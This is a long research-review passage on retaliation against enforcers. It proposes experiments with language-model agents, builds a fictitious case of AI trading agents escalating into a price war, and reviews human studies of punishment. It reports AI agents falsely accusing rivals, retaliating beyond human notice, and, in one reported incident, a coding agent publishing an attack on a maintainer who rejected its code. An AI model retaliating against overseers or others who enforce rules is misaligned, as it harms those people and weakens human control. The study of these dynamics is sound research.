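The taking game that Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis used with people needs few changes. Agent A may take money from agent B, an enforcer may fine A, and A may fine the enforcer in return. Three features vary, which gives eight conditions:

| Feature | The two versions | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | A can strike back, or the game ends after the sanction | Whether enforcers hold back when they are at risk |
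| Enforcer | B, the victim, or an outsider who lost nothing | Whether A strikes back less at an outsider, as people do |
| Authority | The rules appoint the enforcer, or it steps in on its own initiative | Whether an official role protects the enforcer |

Prices and fines must be the same in every condition, and the instructions must tell A who punished it and by how much.

Three measures would be enough. The retaliation rate is the share of punished agents that pay to strike back. The drop in enforcement is the share of offences that enforcers punish when they are safe from retaliation, minus the share they punish when the offender can retaliate. The response ratio is the amount a punished agent takes from its enforcer in return, divided by the amount it lost, averaged over all punished agents, with those that do nothing counted as zero. Suppose enforcers take 9 units from each of 100 agents,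 and 30 of them take 6 units each in return. The retaliation rate is 30 per cent and the response ratio is 0.3 × 6/9 = 0.2.

If the same model plays both enforcer and target, and it punishes mildly, the target may never receive a sanction harsh enough to reveal how vengeful it is. Bin Tareaf ran into this problem with bargaining games, in which seven of nine models never received the offers needed to distinguish the competing explanations. The solution was to show every model the same fixed list of offers. Here, the experimenter would show A a fixed list of sanctions, from very light to ruinous, and record its reply to each. The replies would also show whether the response ratio rises with the harshness of the sanction.

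The experiment also needs a condition in which A loses the same amount by chance and may then cut another player's income. An agent that attacks just as often after bad luck is not retaliating. (Some models might spend points in that stage merely because the instructions offer it.)

An experiment needs about 78 punished agents in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between victims and outsiders as large as the human one. Running that many language-model agents is cheap, but repeated runs of one model on one prompt can be nearly identical. In the bargaining and contribution games that Bin Tareaf ran, several models gave the same answer in every run. Small changes of format can also affect behaviour more than the rules do. Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less when two actions in a prisoner's dilemma appeared in the opposite order. The 78 runs in each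 group should therefore use different wordings and layouts, and the whole experiment should be repeated with several models.

Experimenters need to take the same care with instructions about goals. In a single encounter, an agent told to maximise its own score has no reason to give up points for revenge, so a retaliation rate of zero would show only that it can follow instructions. The experiment should include a version without a stated goal, and one in which the same agents meet again, where revenge could raise an agent's score by deterring the enforcer. Experimenters should also change the story and the payoffs, because the classic games are probably in the models' training data. Bin Tareaf set up a repeated game in which cooperating always gave the higher payoff, and Qwen3-32B still defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, as if it were playing the textbook version.

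Because A can reply only once, this design measures the response ratio for the first step only. A follow-up could test whether feuds develop by letting the enforcer respond to A and then letting A respond again.

### How far these results carry to current models

Most of these experiments used models that are small or now old. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collected their data in the first months of 2025, and GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024. Bin Tareaf's tests are recent but were limited to models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf warns that the results do not establish how the most capable models behave.

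Trends across models are little help in predicting how an untested model will punish. Within Qwen 2.5, the targeting slope changed sign three times from the smallest model to the largest, though one of the negative values was close to zero. Behaviour can also change greatly between generations. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, while Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in all of them. Reasoning made outsiders less willing to punish in two model families and more willing in two others. One model's punishment rate is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and even weaker evidence about another company's model.

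Weaker and stronger models differ in one way that bears on retaliation. The Qwen 2.5 agents showed almost no sign of planning for the end of the game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* contrasts them with a benchmark of twenty-five models that did stop cooperating in a known last round. Bin Tareaf tested twelve models, including one reasoning model, which was told that refusing an offer would earn it 40 points. It rejected offers of 37 or less in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. It was the only one of the twelve to set its limit where the payoffs required.

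If newer models follow incentives this closely, they may retaliate mainly when doing so would deter an enforcer they will meet again, and seldom when they gain nothing from it. This is an inference from bargaining and contribution games, and it rests largely on a single small model. If it holds, testing capable agents only in one-shot experiments could make them look more peaceful than they would be in deployment.

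The games also give an agent only one way to hurt its punisher, by spending points at a stated rate. A deployed agent might refuse a request, withhold information or file a false report, as some agents did against rivals in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. An experiment that counts only points spent on punishment would miss all of these.

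## How enforcement among competing AI agents could start retaliation cycles

When an AI agent trades for a firm, most of the ways it can retaliate look like ordinary business. The firms and figures in the following case are fictitious.

Three wholesalers sell office supplies on the same online platform. Each uses an AI agent to set prices, take orders and buy stock from the other two when its own runs short. The agents share their firms' names, Aster, Birch and Cedar. They can reserve one another's stock for free, and by custom they buy or release it within an hour. Without this custom, one agent could keep all its rivals' stock reserved, leaving them nothing to sell. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI agents can fail or do harm when they interact, gives a similar example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose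 later.

### One suspected violation, step by step

On Monday, Birch reserves most of Aster's printer paper and holds it for six hours without buying any because its payments fail. Aster's log records the reservation and the sales it prevented, but not the reason, so Aster can't tell whether Birch had payment problems or wanted to keep the paper off the market. The dispute could end here if Aster asked for an explanation and Birch sent its payment records. But an agent that had been hoarding would also blame failed payments, so the answer helps only if Aster can check it.

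On Tuesday, Aster stops selling to Birch for three days and gives no reason. This costs Aster 300 dollars in lost profit and Birch 900, the same 1-to-3 ratio as in the games. But some of Birch's customers buy from Aster instead, so Aster earns 400 dollars from them and ends up 100 dollars ahead.

Birch sees the refusals and sees its customers leaving for Aster. Its records show a failed payment but no offence. Aster may be short of paper, punishing Birch, or trying to take Birch's customers, and the last explanation fits what Birch can see at least as well as the others. A notice naming the offence and the punishment's end date would let Birch produce its records or wait until Friday.

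If Birch decides to reply, it has several options:

| Birch's reply | Cost to Birch | What Aster observes | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sell to Aster | The profit on those sales | A refusal, which may look like a shortage | Aster's customers |
| Complain to the platform | Almost nothing | An inquiry or a penalty, perhaps without the complainant's name | The platform's staff |
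| Accuse Aster publicly | Almost nothing, unless somebody disproves the claim | The accusation and its author | Every firm that trades with Aster |
| Cut prices on Aster's best-selling goods | Part of the profit on every sale | A lower price, which may look like ordinary competition | Cedar, which sells the same goods |

Aster may fail to recognise some of these as replies. It may also mistake an unrelated event for a reply, such as Birch really running out of stock. Two of the options cost almost nothing, whereas every retaliation in the laboratory games costs money.

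On Wednesday, Birch cuts its prices. Over the next few days, the cuts cost Aster 900 dollars, as much as Birch lost from the sanction, so the response ratio is 1. They also cost Cedar, which had no part in the dispute, 900 dollars, so the total harm is twice that of the sanction.

Cedar sees only that Birch has undercut it. It may infer that Birch wants to drive it out of business, and it matches Birch's new prices. Aster now sees two rivals cut their prices on the same day and may infer that they are working together. If Aster responds by refusing to sell to either of them, Cedar has a grievance too. A rule requiring a person to approve large price cuts could still end the chain, provided that person calls the other firms before approving anything.

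No step in this chain depends on anger. Each agent protects its firm's profits with the information it has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines conflict broadly enough to cover such cases. Agents are in conflict whenever they end up with an outcome that some of them could improve on without making any of the others worse off. (The definition considers only the agents involved. The wholesalers' customers would enjoy the price war.)

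The same survey cites tests in which language models had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In related work, agents often responded to one agent's overuse by taking more themselves. These results show that agents can ruin a shared resource, but are weak evidence of retaliation, because an agent that takes more fish may be trying to get them before they run out rather than punishing anyone.

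Enforcement among competing AI agents could start a retaliation cycle in several ways, and the evidence for them varies. The headings below mark each one as observed (in systems people use), simulated (in experiments with software agents) or argued (by reasoning alone).

### The enforcer gains from its rival's loss (partly simulated, partly argued)

Aster's fee in the enforcer's condition is negative because it earns 100 dollars from the sanction. Even if Aster cared nothing about the custom, it would have reason to punish Birch as long as it expected retaliation to cost it less than 100 dollars. It would also have reason to punish on poor evidence or to invent an offence.

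In simulations, some of the language-model agents that Ye and Steinhardt tested accused innocent rivals, which supports the first part of this route. The second part, in which the accused agent suspects a selfish motive and so retaliates, is an inference from the taking game, where people retaliated more against victims than against outsiders. Outsiders are hard to find among competitors. If Cedar had punished Birch on Aster's behalf, Cedar too would have won some of Birch's customers.

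### The agents follow different norms (simulated)

Firms may train their agents separately and teach them different ideas of fairness. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied what happens when such agents interact.

In a simple game, two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first earns 4 and the second earns 1. If both choose S, each earns 2. If they choose differently, neither earns anything. An agent designed to maximise the total chooses B, which yields 5 rather than 4, while an agent designed to do the best for whoever earns less chooses S, which gives that agent 2 rather than 1. Both principles are impartial, but two agents that follow different ones earn nothing.

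That game involves no punishment, but a second one does. In it, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. They must step on shared coins together to collect them, and only the agent of the matching colour can take the others. Always collecting the shared coins produces the highest total but favours one agent. A standard that also counts inequality lets the disadvantaged agent occasionally take a coin of its own colour.

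The agents used a form of tit-for-tat in which each cooperated according to its own standard and switched to punishment when it detected a departure from that standard. When their standards differed, an agent treated some of the other's moves as defection and punished them, even though those moves followed an impartial standard. A partner using the same algorithm could then treat the punishment as defection and retaliate, starting a feud, though this last step is an inference.

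Stastny and colleagues tested a remedy that gives each agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. Before punishing, the agent checks whether the other's conduct fits a different standard. If it does, the agent picks again from its own set and keeps cooperating. Coordination then failed only when the two sets had no standard in common. Results improved considerably even when only one agent was flexible.

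An agent flexible enough to accept either standard is also easy to exploit, because it ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. A firm therefore gains by deploying a stubborn agent against flexible ones, and if every firm does so, the disagreement returns. The task was also easier in the experiment than it would be on a platform, because each agent knew exactly what the other gained from every outcome. But the agents in the experiment could not ask each other which rule they were following, as language-model agents could.

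### The enforcer misreads what happened (simulated)

Aster mistook a failed payment for hoarding. Such mistakes can make up most of an enforcer's sanctions even when it detects violations accurately. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reservations break the custom, and Aster catches all of them but also flags 2 per cent of the rest. It then punishes about 30 firms, about 20 of which did nothing wrong. Among the people Fehl and colleagues studied, a first sanction against someone who had not clearly broken the norm led to a feud about twice as often as a justified one. Whether AI agents respond the same way is unknown.

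Pricing algorithms have made this kind of error in simulations. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues had algorithms learn to set high prices together in a market where they could not reliably tell whether a rival had cheated. The algorithms responded to low prices with price wars, even when the cause was a fall in demand rather than cheating. These wars were harshest at the start and then faded instead of escalating into a feud.

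### Replies escape human attention (observed on a small scale)

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that delegating decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. The effect of speed depends on the response ratio. If the ratio is well below 1, faster replies only bring the same total harm sooner. If it is 1.1 and the agents reply once a minute without running out of money, the expected harm of the sixtieth reply is about 300 times that of the first sanction. A supervisor who checks once an hour would be too late to prevent this escalation.

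The longest real record of automated agents undoing one another's work comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots that make routine edits. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues examined every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the article.

Over the ten years, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese. Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other in turn, typically about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted years. The counts were high partly because bots edit so much, and reverts made up a smaller share of their edits than of people's. Tsvetkova and colleagues still concluded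 that bots designed to be helpful could keep reverting each other because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts involved links between language editions. Wikipedia began storing those links centrally in 2013, so the researchers believed that this conflict had already ended.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that most reverts between bots were conflicts. For example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires. Geiger and Halfaker used the notes that bots leave with their edits to classify reverts in seven language editions. On English Wikipedia, about 94 per cent of reverts between bots were routine upkeep of links between languages or of redirects that pointed to other redirects. They identified only 1.39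 per cent as fights, although they thought they had probably missed some.

Their reading is more convincing because they looked at what the edits did, not just how many there were. They still found a few real fights. FrescoBot shortened certain links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form in its next daily update. The two bots exchanged 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 before anybody noticed. In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II exchanged 41 reverts on a single page in four days. CyberBot II was supposed to rescue references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of them, and AnomieBOT put them back. These two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages.

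The slow fight lasted longer than the fast one because people took over two years to notice it. Each fight ended quickly once someone raised the problem with the developer. A human supervisor therefore has to notice an exchange as well as be fast enough to stop it, and the notes agents write may not help. CyberBot II kept labelling its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting them.

Each bot in these fights was repeating its own task, and the tasks happened to conflict, but neither bot was punishing the other. The Wikipedia record therefore shows that automated agents can keep undoing each other's work for a long time without a motive for revenge, but it provides little evidence of how an agent responds to a sanction.

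### Copies of one model react alike or join in (argued, with mixed results from simulation)

Competing firms may well build their agents on the same language model. Suppose four of Aster's trading partners do so, and each of their agents has a 30 per cent chance of siding with Birch after a public accusation. If the agents decide independently, at least one sides with Birch 76 per cent of the time, but all four seldom do. If they always decide alike, all four side with Birch 30 per cent of the time, and none do otherwise. The average number of allies is 1.2 in both cases. Identical reactions therefore make the dispute less likely to spread, but much larger if it does.

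Similarity between agents could also discourage attacks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does. If the agent attacks, the copy will probably attack too, so the agent does better to refrain.

An experiment with recent models gives this argument little support. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each play against copies of themselves. In every round, each agent chose to attack or do nothing. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst: attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The copies went to war in 65 per cent of 80 games, nearly always in the first round. (Nothing in the description of the prompt suggests that the agents knew they faced a copy.)

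In about half of the wars, one copy of the agent attacked while the other did nothing, even though both had the same rules and no history to go on.

The share of games that ended in war rose from 65 per cent with two agents to 81.3 per cent with three. Chupilkin links the rise to greater fear of being attacked first, which the agents' written reasoning supports. But a third agent is also one more agent that might attack. If all agents were equally likely to attack and chose independently, that alone would raise the rate to about 79 per cent. In two-agent games, public messages reduced the rate to 42.5 per cent. The game ended with the first attack, so it measures readiness to strike first and cannot show retaliation.

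### A coding agent that attacked the person who rejected its work (observed)

Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how an AI agent publicly attacked him in February 2026 after he enforced a rule against it. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The project requires a person to take part in every new code contribution. The agent submitted code anyway, for a task set aside for beginners, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him by name, which he describes as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

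Shambaugh offers two explanations. A person may have told the agent to write the article or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the behaviour may have developed from the agent's "soul" file, a description of its personality that both its operator and the agent could edit. The default file included instructions to be helpful, have opinions and be resourceful. He suggests that an agent with these instructions might have treated the rejection as an attack on its purpose. He thinks the danger is much the same either way, because the agent was willing to write the article.

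Whether a person ordered the attack matters for predicting how other agents will behave. If someone did, the attack shows that people can use agents to retaliate, but if nobody did, agents with ordinary instructions may retaliate on their own. The operator later came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. By then the agent's file contained the line "Don't stand down", and the operator could not say which model had introduced or changed some of the lines, so the agent's own part in the attack is unclear.

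The article took the agent almost no effort and persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its article. His estimate may be biased because he was the article's target, and he is a person, not another AI agent. The case is still a real example of the low-effort public accusation that Birch could have made against Aster.

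### Why agents might let a sanction pass

An agent without anger or pride might, unlike many people, accept a sanction, correct its behaviour and carry on. Punished algorithms did something close to this in one well-known simulation.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms learned by trial and error, keeping a table of how profitable each price had been after each combination of recent prices. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically charged well above the competitive price. (This was cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense.)

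The researchers then forced one algorithm to undercut its rival for one round. The rival cut its price in response, which made the deviation unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Most of these price wars ended after five to seven rounds, with both algorithms back at their old prices.

The punishments were often much larger than the offences. When one algorithm deviated from a shared price of 1.78, its rival cut its own price by about 13 per cent however small the deviation was, even if it was a cut of only about 2 per cent, to 1.74. The punished algorithm did not retaliate, although in that case the price cut used as punishment was nearly six times as large as the original one. It lowered its price to about the same level as its rival's, and then both prices rose again together.

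Forgiveness was useful to these algorithms because they often deviated by accident. They tried random prices while learning, so an algorithm that never stopped punishing would soon have caused a permanent price war. Calvano and colleagues never observed such a strategy. The algorithms also remembered only the previous round's prices, so they could not punish a rival for anything earlier. A language-model agent with access to its firm's records could remember Birch's conduct for years.

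Each algorithm also had the advantage of having learned alongside the rival it then faced. Agents from different firms would not have learned together, and the coin game shows how badly such encounters can go. There is also some dispute about what such algorithms learn. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reaffirmed that the strategies are genuinely collusive when the algorithms explore prices at random.

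### Goals and instructions that would bring retaliation back

An agent can retaliate without anger if retaliation serves its goal. The pricing algorithms were designed only to maximise long-run profit, and they learned to punish because punishing protected that profit. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory, so that they could not punish, the extra profit from high prices almost disappeared. It also fell sharply when the researchers gave future profits less weight. A firm that tells its agent to maximise long-run profit and lets it remember what rivals do may get an agent that punishes without being told to, though this extrapolates from simple algorithms to more complex agents. Whether such an agent also forgives may depend on how often it encountered honest mistakes in training.

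Rewarding agents for beating rivals is more dangerous. If Aster's reward is its own profit minus Birch's, a sanction that costs Aster 300 dollars and Birch 900 is worth 600 to Aster, even if it wins no new customers and doesn't change Birch's behaviour. A reply on the same terms is worth 600 to Birch and cancels Aster's gain. Both firms are then 1,200 dollars poorer and neither is ahead, but either agent would still gain 600 by striking again. Targets for market share or rank could have a similar effect.

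Reasonable-sounding instructions about how an agent should behave can also lead to retaliation. An agent told to stand firm, defend its company's reputation or always answer an attack may treat a sanction as an attack and respond in kind. Telling agents to treat others as they are treated is also risky, because two agents that strictly reciprocate can turn one mistake into an endless exchange of retaliation.

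Agents may also learn to be vengeful from human-generated data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that developers could reduce this vengefulness by changing the data or the training process, but that adjusting other agents' goals probably won't always be possible.

Finally, a firm may want its agent to threaten retaliation to deter unfair sanctions. The same survey notes that such commitments can be used for defence as well as coercion. But an agent that carries out its threat automatically can't allow for mistakes. If Birch had publicly committed to cutting its prices after any refusal to trade, it would have started the price war even if Aster had only run out of paper.

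## What curbs retaliation in human groups

A group can keep Dan from striking back at Ann in two ways. It can give her institutional backing, meaning rules and powers that protect her by making retaliation impossible or not worthwhile for him. Or it can establish her legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to her accept her right to punish. If Dan accepts her right to fine him, he no longer wants revenge. Institutional backing and legitimacy are easy to confuse because a judge usually has both.

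Dan's decision to retaliate has the same form as Ann's decision to punish. Suppose revenge is worth $w$ points to him, striking back costs him a fee of $c$, and there is a probability $p$ that somebody will take $s$ points from him for doing it. He retaliates when

$$w > c + ps$$

Dan strikes back if revenge is worth 5 points to him and he loses 3 points by taking it. If there is an even chance that Ben or Carla will then take 9 points from him, his expected loss rises to 3 + 9/2 = 7.5 points, and he holds back. He also holds back, even with no threat, if he thinks the fine was fair and revenge is worth only 2 points to him. Ann is safe from revenge in both cases, but she may not know whether the threat or the fairness of the fine stopped him.

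Protection raises the right-hand side of this condition, and acceptance lowers the left. Both make retaliation less likely and can also make it smaller. A rule that caps replies at 3 points limits what Ann can lose, however angry Dan is. A target who thinks he deserved a fine, but a lighter one, may retaliate only a little.

An enforcer can have one without the other:

| | People accept her right to punish | People reject it |
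|---|---|---|
| She has protection | A judge in a trusted court | A tax inspector under a government that taxpayers despise |
| She has none | A village elder without formal powers | A passenger who tells off a stranger who thinks it is none of her business |

If Dan held back only because of Ben and Carla, he may retaliate when they aren't looking, or in a way they can't trace. The village elder needs no guard while people accept her, but this leaves her with no defence if someone doesn't.

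### Safety in numbers

Punishing as a group may be safer than punishing alone. If Ann fines Dan and there is a one-in-three chance that he will take 9 points from her in return, she expects to lose 3 points to revenge. If Ben and Carla share the fine with her, each paying 1 point, and Dan still has enough points to retaliate against only one person, each of the three expects to lose 1 point to revenge. If he has enough to retaliate against all three, each is as exposed as Ann was alone, although he has to spend three times as many points.

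In *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019) tested whether people like to punish together. They recruited 4,320 Americans online and put them in groups of three. Each player either cooperated, which earned everybody 2 units, or defected, which earned only that player 5. Two of the three could then each pay 1 unit to take 3 from the third. Each of these two said whether she would punish if the other did, and whether she would if the other did not.

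Most people never punished. Of the 584 who did, 43 per cent punished only if the other player also punished, 32 per cent punished either way, and 25 per cent punished only if the other player did not. In the first of the two studies, punishment by the other player raised the punishment rate from 11.1 to 15.5 per cent.

Players who punished only when another player did too were not looking for safety, because the target could not retaliate. They agreed slightly more than other punishers that they did not want to earn less than their fellow punisher or let her down. A real risk of retaliation might make them keener to act together, but that is a theoretical prediction that the experiment did not test.

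Someone also has to punish first, and people who punish only when others do won't. The players who punished regardless of what the other did reported more anger than those who waited (3.8 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale). If the same is true outside the experiment, the first person to punish will often be angry. In the taking game, people retaliated most against punishers whom they could suspect of wanting revenge. These results suggest that coordination protects enforcers best when they agree to act before any of them does, though no experiment has tested the two results together.

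### Letting an authority punish

A group can go further and transfer the power to punish from its members to a central authority. Kamei and Putterman, in *In Broad Daylight*, trace the argument for this to John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke thought that government rather than private citizens should punish, because offenders resist, which makes punishing "dangerous, and frequently destructive" to those who attempt it. In his account, people therefore willingly give up their right to punish to the state. Kamei and Putterman add that feuds, if common and serious, could explain why modern societies prefer formal enforcement and try to suppress private enforcement.

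A formal authority changes several terms in the enforcer's condition at once, even if the person punished thinks the punishment is unfair. If Ann, Ben and Carla each pay 1 point for an official to fine Dan, nobody bears the whole fee, and Dan has no particular neighbour to blame. The official may also have more power than Dan, in which case he would lose a lot by striking back at her.

People do not always want such an authority, however, even when it offers safety from retaliation. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) let players of a public goods game move between environments with different punishment rules, and varied how well players could see one another's contributions. In theory, players should have chosen central punishment unless contributions were very hard to observe. In the experiment, the success of central punishment depended on how visibility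 interacted with the avoidance of antisocial punishment.

Groups can also vote on a rule for punishing, so that nobody decides individual cases. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, review this research and conclude that voting for a punishment rule works well when the same people play repeatedly. It may work less well when people meet only once or differ in what they stand to gain. Players with unequal benefits also disagree about what the norm requires and start the most feuds, so voting may help least in the groups most prone to feuding.

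### Punishing those who strike back

When there is no authority, Ben and Carla can protect Ann by punishing Dan if he retaliates. Kamei and Putterman let players do this in an experiment at Brown University, where 324 students played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four with the usual payoffs and the 1-to-3 rate. In two reference conditions, each round had one punishment stage and players never learned who had punished them. In the other six conditions, players could respond to punishment, either in a separate stage immediately afterwards or in the next round's ordinary punishment stage.

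| What players learned about punishment | Separate stage for responding | Record of earlier rounds | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total they received (labels changed every round) | No | No | 14.5 | 26.6 |
| Who punished them | No | Last round only | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Who punished them | Yes | No | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Who punished them | Yes | Yes | 13.7 | 26.6 |
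| Only the total they received (labels stayed the same) | No | No | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Who punished whom | No | Yes | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Who punished whom | Yes | No | 14.9 | 26.4 |
| Who punished whom | Yes | Yes | 18.3 | 29.5 |

Players who knew only who had punished them could use the separate stage only against those punishers, whereas fully informed players could punish anyone. Contributions were lowest when players could use that stage only for revenge and saw no record of the past. This agrees with the earlier revenge-only experiments, but the drop from 14.5 to 10.3 points narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.082). Contributions were highest when everyone saw who had punished whom, could punish anyone, and had the full record on screen. The rise from 14.0 to 18.3 points was significant (p = 0.014). Each condition had about ten groups.

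Kamei and Putterman looked for signs that bystanders curbed retaliation by punishing retaliators, and found hardly any. Players rarely punished anyone for sanctioning a third player or for failing to punish.

Instead, the punished players themselves became more selective. In the best condition, they answered only 5.6 per cent of sanctions that came from someone who had contributed more than they had. They answered antisocial sanctions 7.6 times as often, or about 43 per cent of the time. In the worst condition, they answered antisocial sanctions only 1.8 times as often as other sanctions. (There were few such replies, and the researchers could not show that the difference between conditions was statistically significant.)

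Kamei and Putterman suspect that players who saw all the punishments learned what the group considered fair to punish, and so accepted deserved fines more readily. But they also point out that a threat can work without being carried out, so Dan may have left Ann alone because he feared Ben and Carla. The experiment cannot distinguish the first explanation, acceptance, from the second, protection, because the fully informed groups differed from the others in three ways at once: they saw more, they could punish more people, and they kept the same labels throughout.

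A delay before players could strike back may have helped as much as full information. Among groups that learned only about their own punishers, those that had to wait until the next round to retaliate contributed 16.5 points, compared with 10.3 for those with a separate stage for revenge (p = 0.005). The wait may have given players time to calm down. It also let them see what they and their punishers had contributed in the meantime. Or the separate stage may have encouraged revenge, since players had nothing else to do in it.

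Kamei, Sharma and Walker studied whether enforcers discipline one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each held 40 points and chose whether to send 16 to the other, which the experimenters tripled. Observers with 60 points each then stated how much they would fine a player in every possible case, at the 1-to-3 rate. Each pair had one observer, three observers, or three who could also fine one another after seeing one another's decisions. The experiment involved 254 students in Newcastle and 262 in Sonipat, in northern India.

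This is what a player earned, after fines, if his partner cooperated:

| | Cooperating, UK | Defecting, UK | Cooperating, India | Defecting, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observer | 72.0 | 88.0 | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| One observer | 70.4 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| Three observers | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| Three observers who could fine one another | 64.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 71.5 |

In the UK, punishment by a single observer did not make exploiting a cooperator unprofitable. With three observers, each punished less, apparently leaving some of the punishment to the others, but together they still removed the gain. When the observers could also fine one another, each punished about as hard as a lone observer, and exploiters lost more than they gained. The fines gave observers a reason to punish harder, because in 55 per cent of cases an observer who had punished an exploiter fined another who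 had punished him less.

In India, observers punished less to begin with, and defection was still profitable when they could fine one another. Letting enforcers fine one another may therefore work in some societies but not others.

In the British experiment, each observer decided how to treat her colleagues in 30 situations, at least 28 of which the computer had invented, so the 55 per cent mostly measures stated intentions. The players in the dilemma did not cooperate significantly more when fines were heavier. Their cooperation rates were 67 per cent with one observer, 81 per cent with three, and 63 per cent with three who could fine one another. They played only once, so they could not learn from the fines.

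Neither experiment showed bystanders deterring retaliation by punishing the people who retaliated. In Kamei and Putterman's experiment, players could retaliate, but bystanders seldom punished on anyone else's behalf. In the British and Indian experiment, the players whom observers fined could not retaliate. The observers did readily punish one another, which shows that enforcers can press a reluctant colleague to act.

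### Elected and randomly chosen enforcers

To isolate the effect of legitimacy, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, compared an elected monitor with a randomly chosen one who had similar powers. The participants were 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, who played a version of the public goods game. As F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) points out, these communities existed before the experiment, unlike the groups of strangers in most laboratory games.

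The farmers responded more to the authority of an elected monitor than to that of a randomly chosen one. Baldassarri and Grossman conclude that cooperation in complex societies depends partly on the legitimacy some people derive from their position, not only on how equals treat one another. Their companion article, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, reports that a central sanctioning authority from inside the community raised cooperation.

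Elected enforcers may also behave differently, which complicates the comparison. Kamei, Sharma and Walker cite an experiment by Marcin and colleagues in which third parties elected by the group punished free riders more severely than unelected third parties did. If elected monitors in Uganda did the same, the farmers may have been responding partly to tougher punishment.

Both Ugandan articles are about cooperation, which is a poor proxy for retaliation. A farmer who contributes more under an elected monitor may accept her right to fine him, or he may just expect her to use it. Either way, his contribution doesn't show what he would do to her after a fine he thought unfair. A direct test would let people retaliate against elected monitors and monitors drawn by lot, with both groups having the same powers and imposing the same fines.

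### Explaining a sanction

Dan might also accept Ann's fine more readily if she tells him what it is for. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, argue that punishment in laboratory games provokes revenge partly because it comes without an explanation, so the target can mistake an attempt to uphold a norm for a personal attack.

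In the experiment, 192 students at the University of Valencia played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 12 groups in each of four conditions. Only the middle ten rounds allowed punishment. Each of these had a punishment stage followed by a second one in which players could respond. In one condition, players could send a message in the first stage that read "One should contribute X", with an amount and one of three ready-made reasons. In another, anyone who punished in the second stage had to write to the target. The third condition had both kinds of message and the fourth had neither.

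| Messages in rounds 11–20 | Contribution, rounds 1–10 | Contribution, rounds 11–20 | Contribution, rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.44 | 10.03 | 5.68 |
| Statement of the norm | 11.14 | 15.03 | 8.12 |
| Compulsory note with second-stage punishment | 8.22 | 15.42 | 9.24 |
| Both | 9.19 | 14.05 | 8.53 |

In the middle rounds, all three kinds of group with messages contributed significantly more than groups without them. For groups that could state the norm, part of this advantage was due to chance, because they were already contributing nearly 3 points more before the rules differed. Their contributions rose by 3.9 points from the first block to the second, compared with 1.6 points in groups without messages. The largest rise, 7.2 points, was in groups where only the second-stage punisher had to write.

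The effect on retaliation was weaker. Players in groups with messages used the second punishment stage significantly less, but only when the analysis controlled for differences in what the punisher and target had contributed. Everyone could use the second stage, so some of this punishment was a delayed response to free riding rather than revenge.

Adding a second stage had barely reduced contributions, so there was also little for the messages to reverse. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, groups with one punishment stage and no messages contributed 10.65 points, hardly more than the 10.03 points contributed by groups that could also respond to punishment. Andrighetto and colleagues think this is because players kept the same labels throughout. Their results therefore show that communication helps groups in which retaliation is possible, but not that it restores cooperation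 after retaliation has reduced it.

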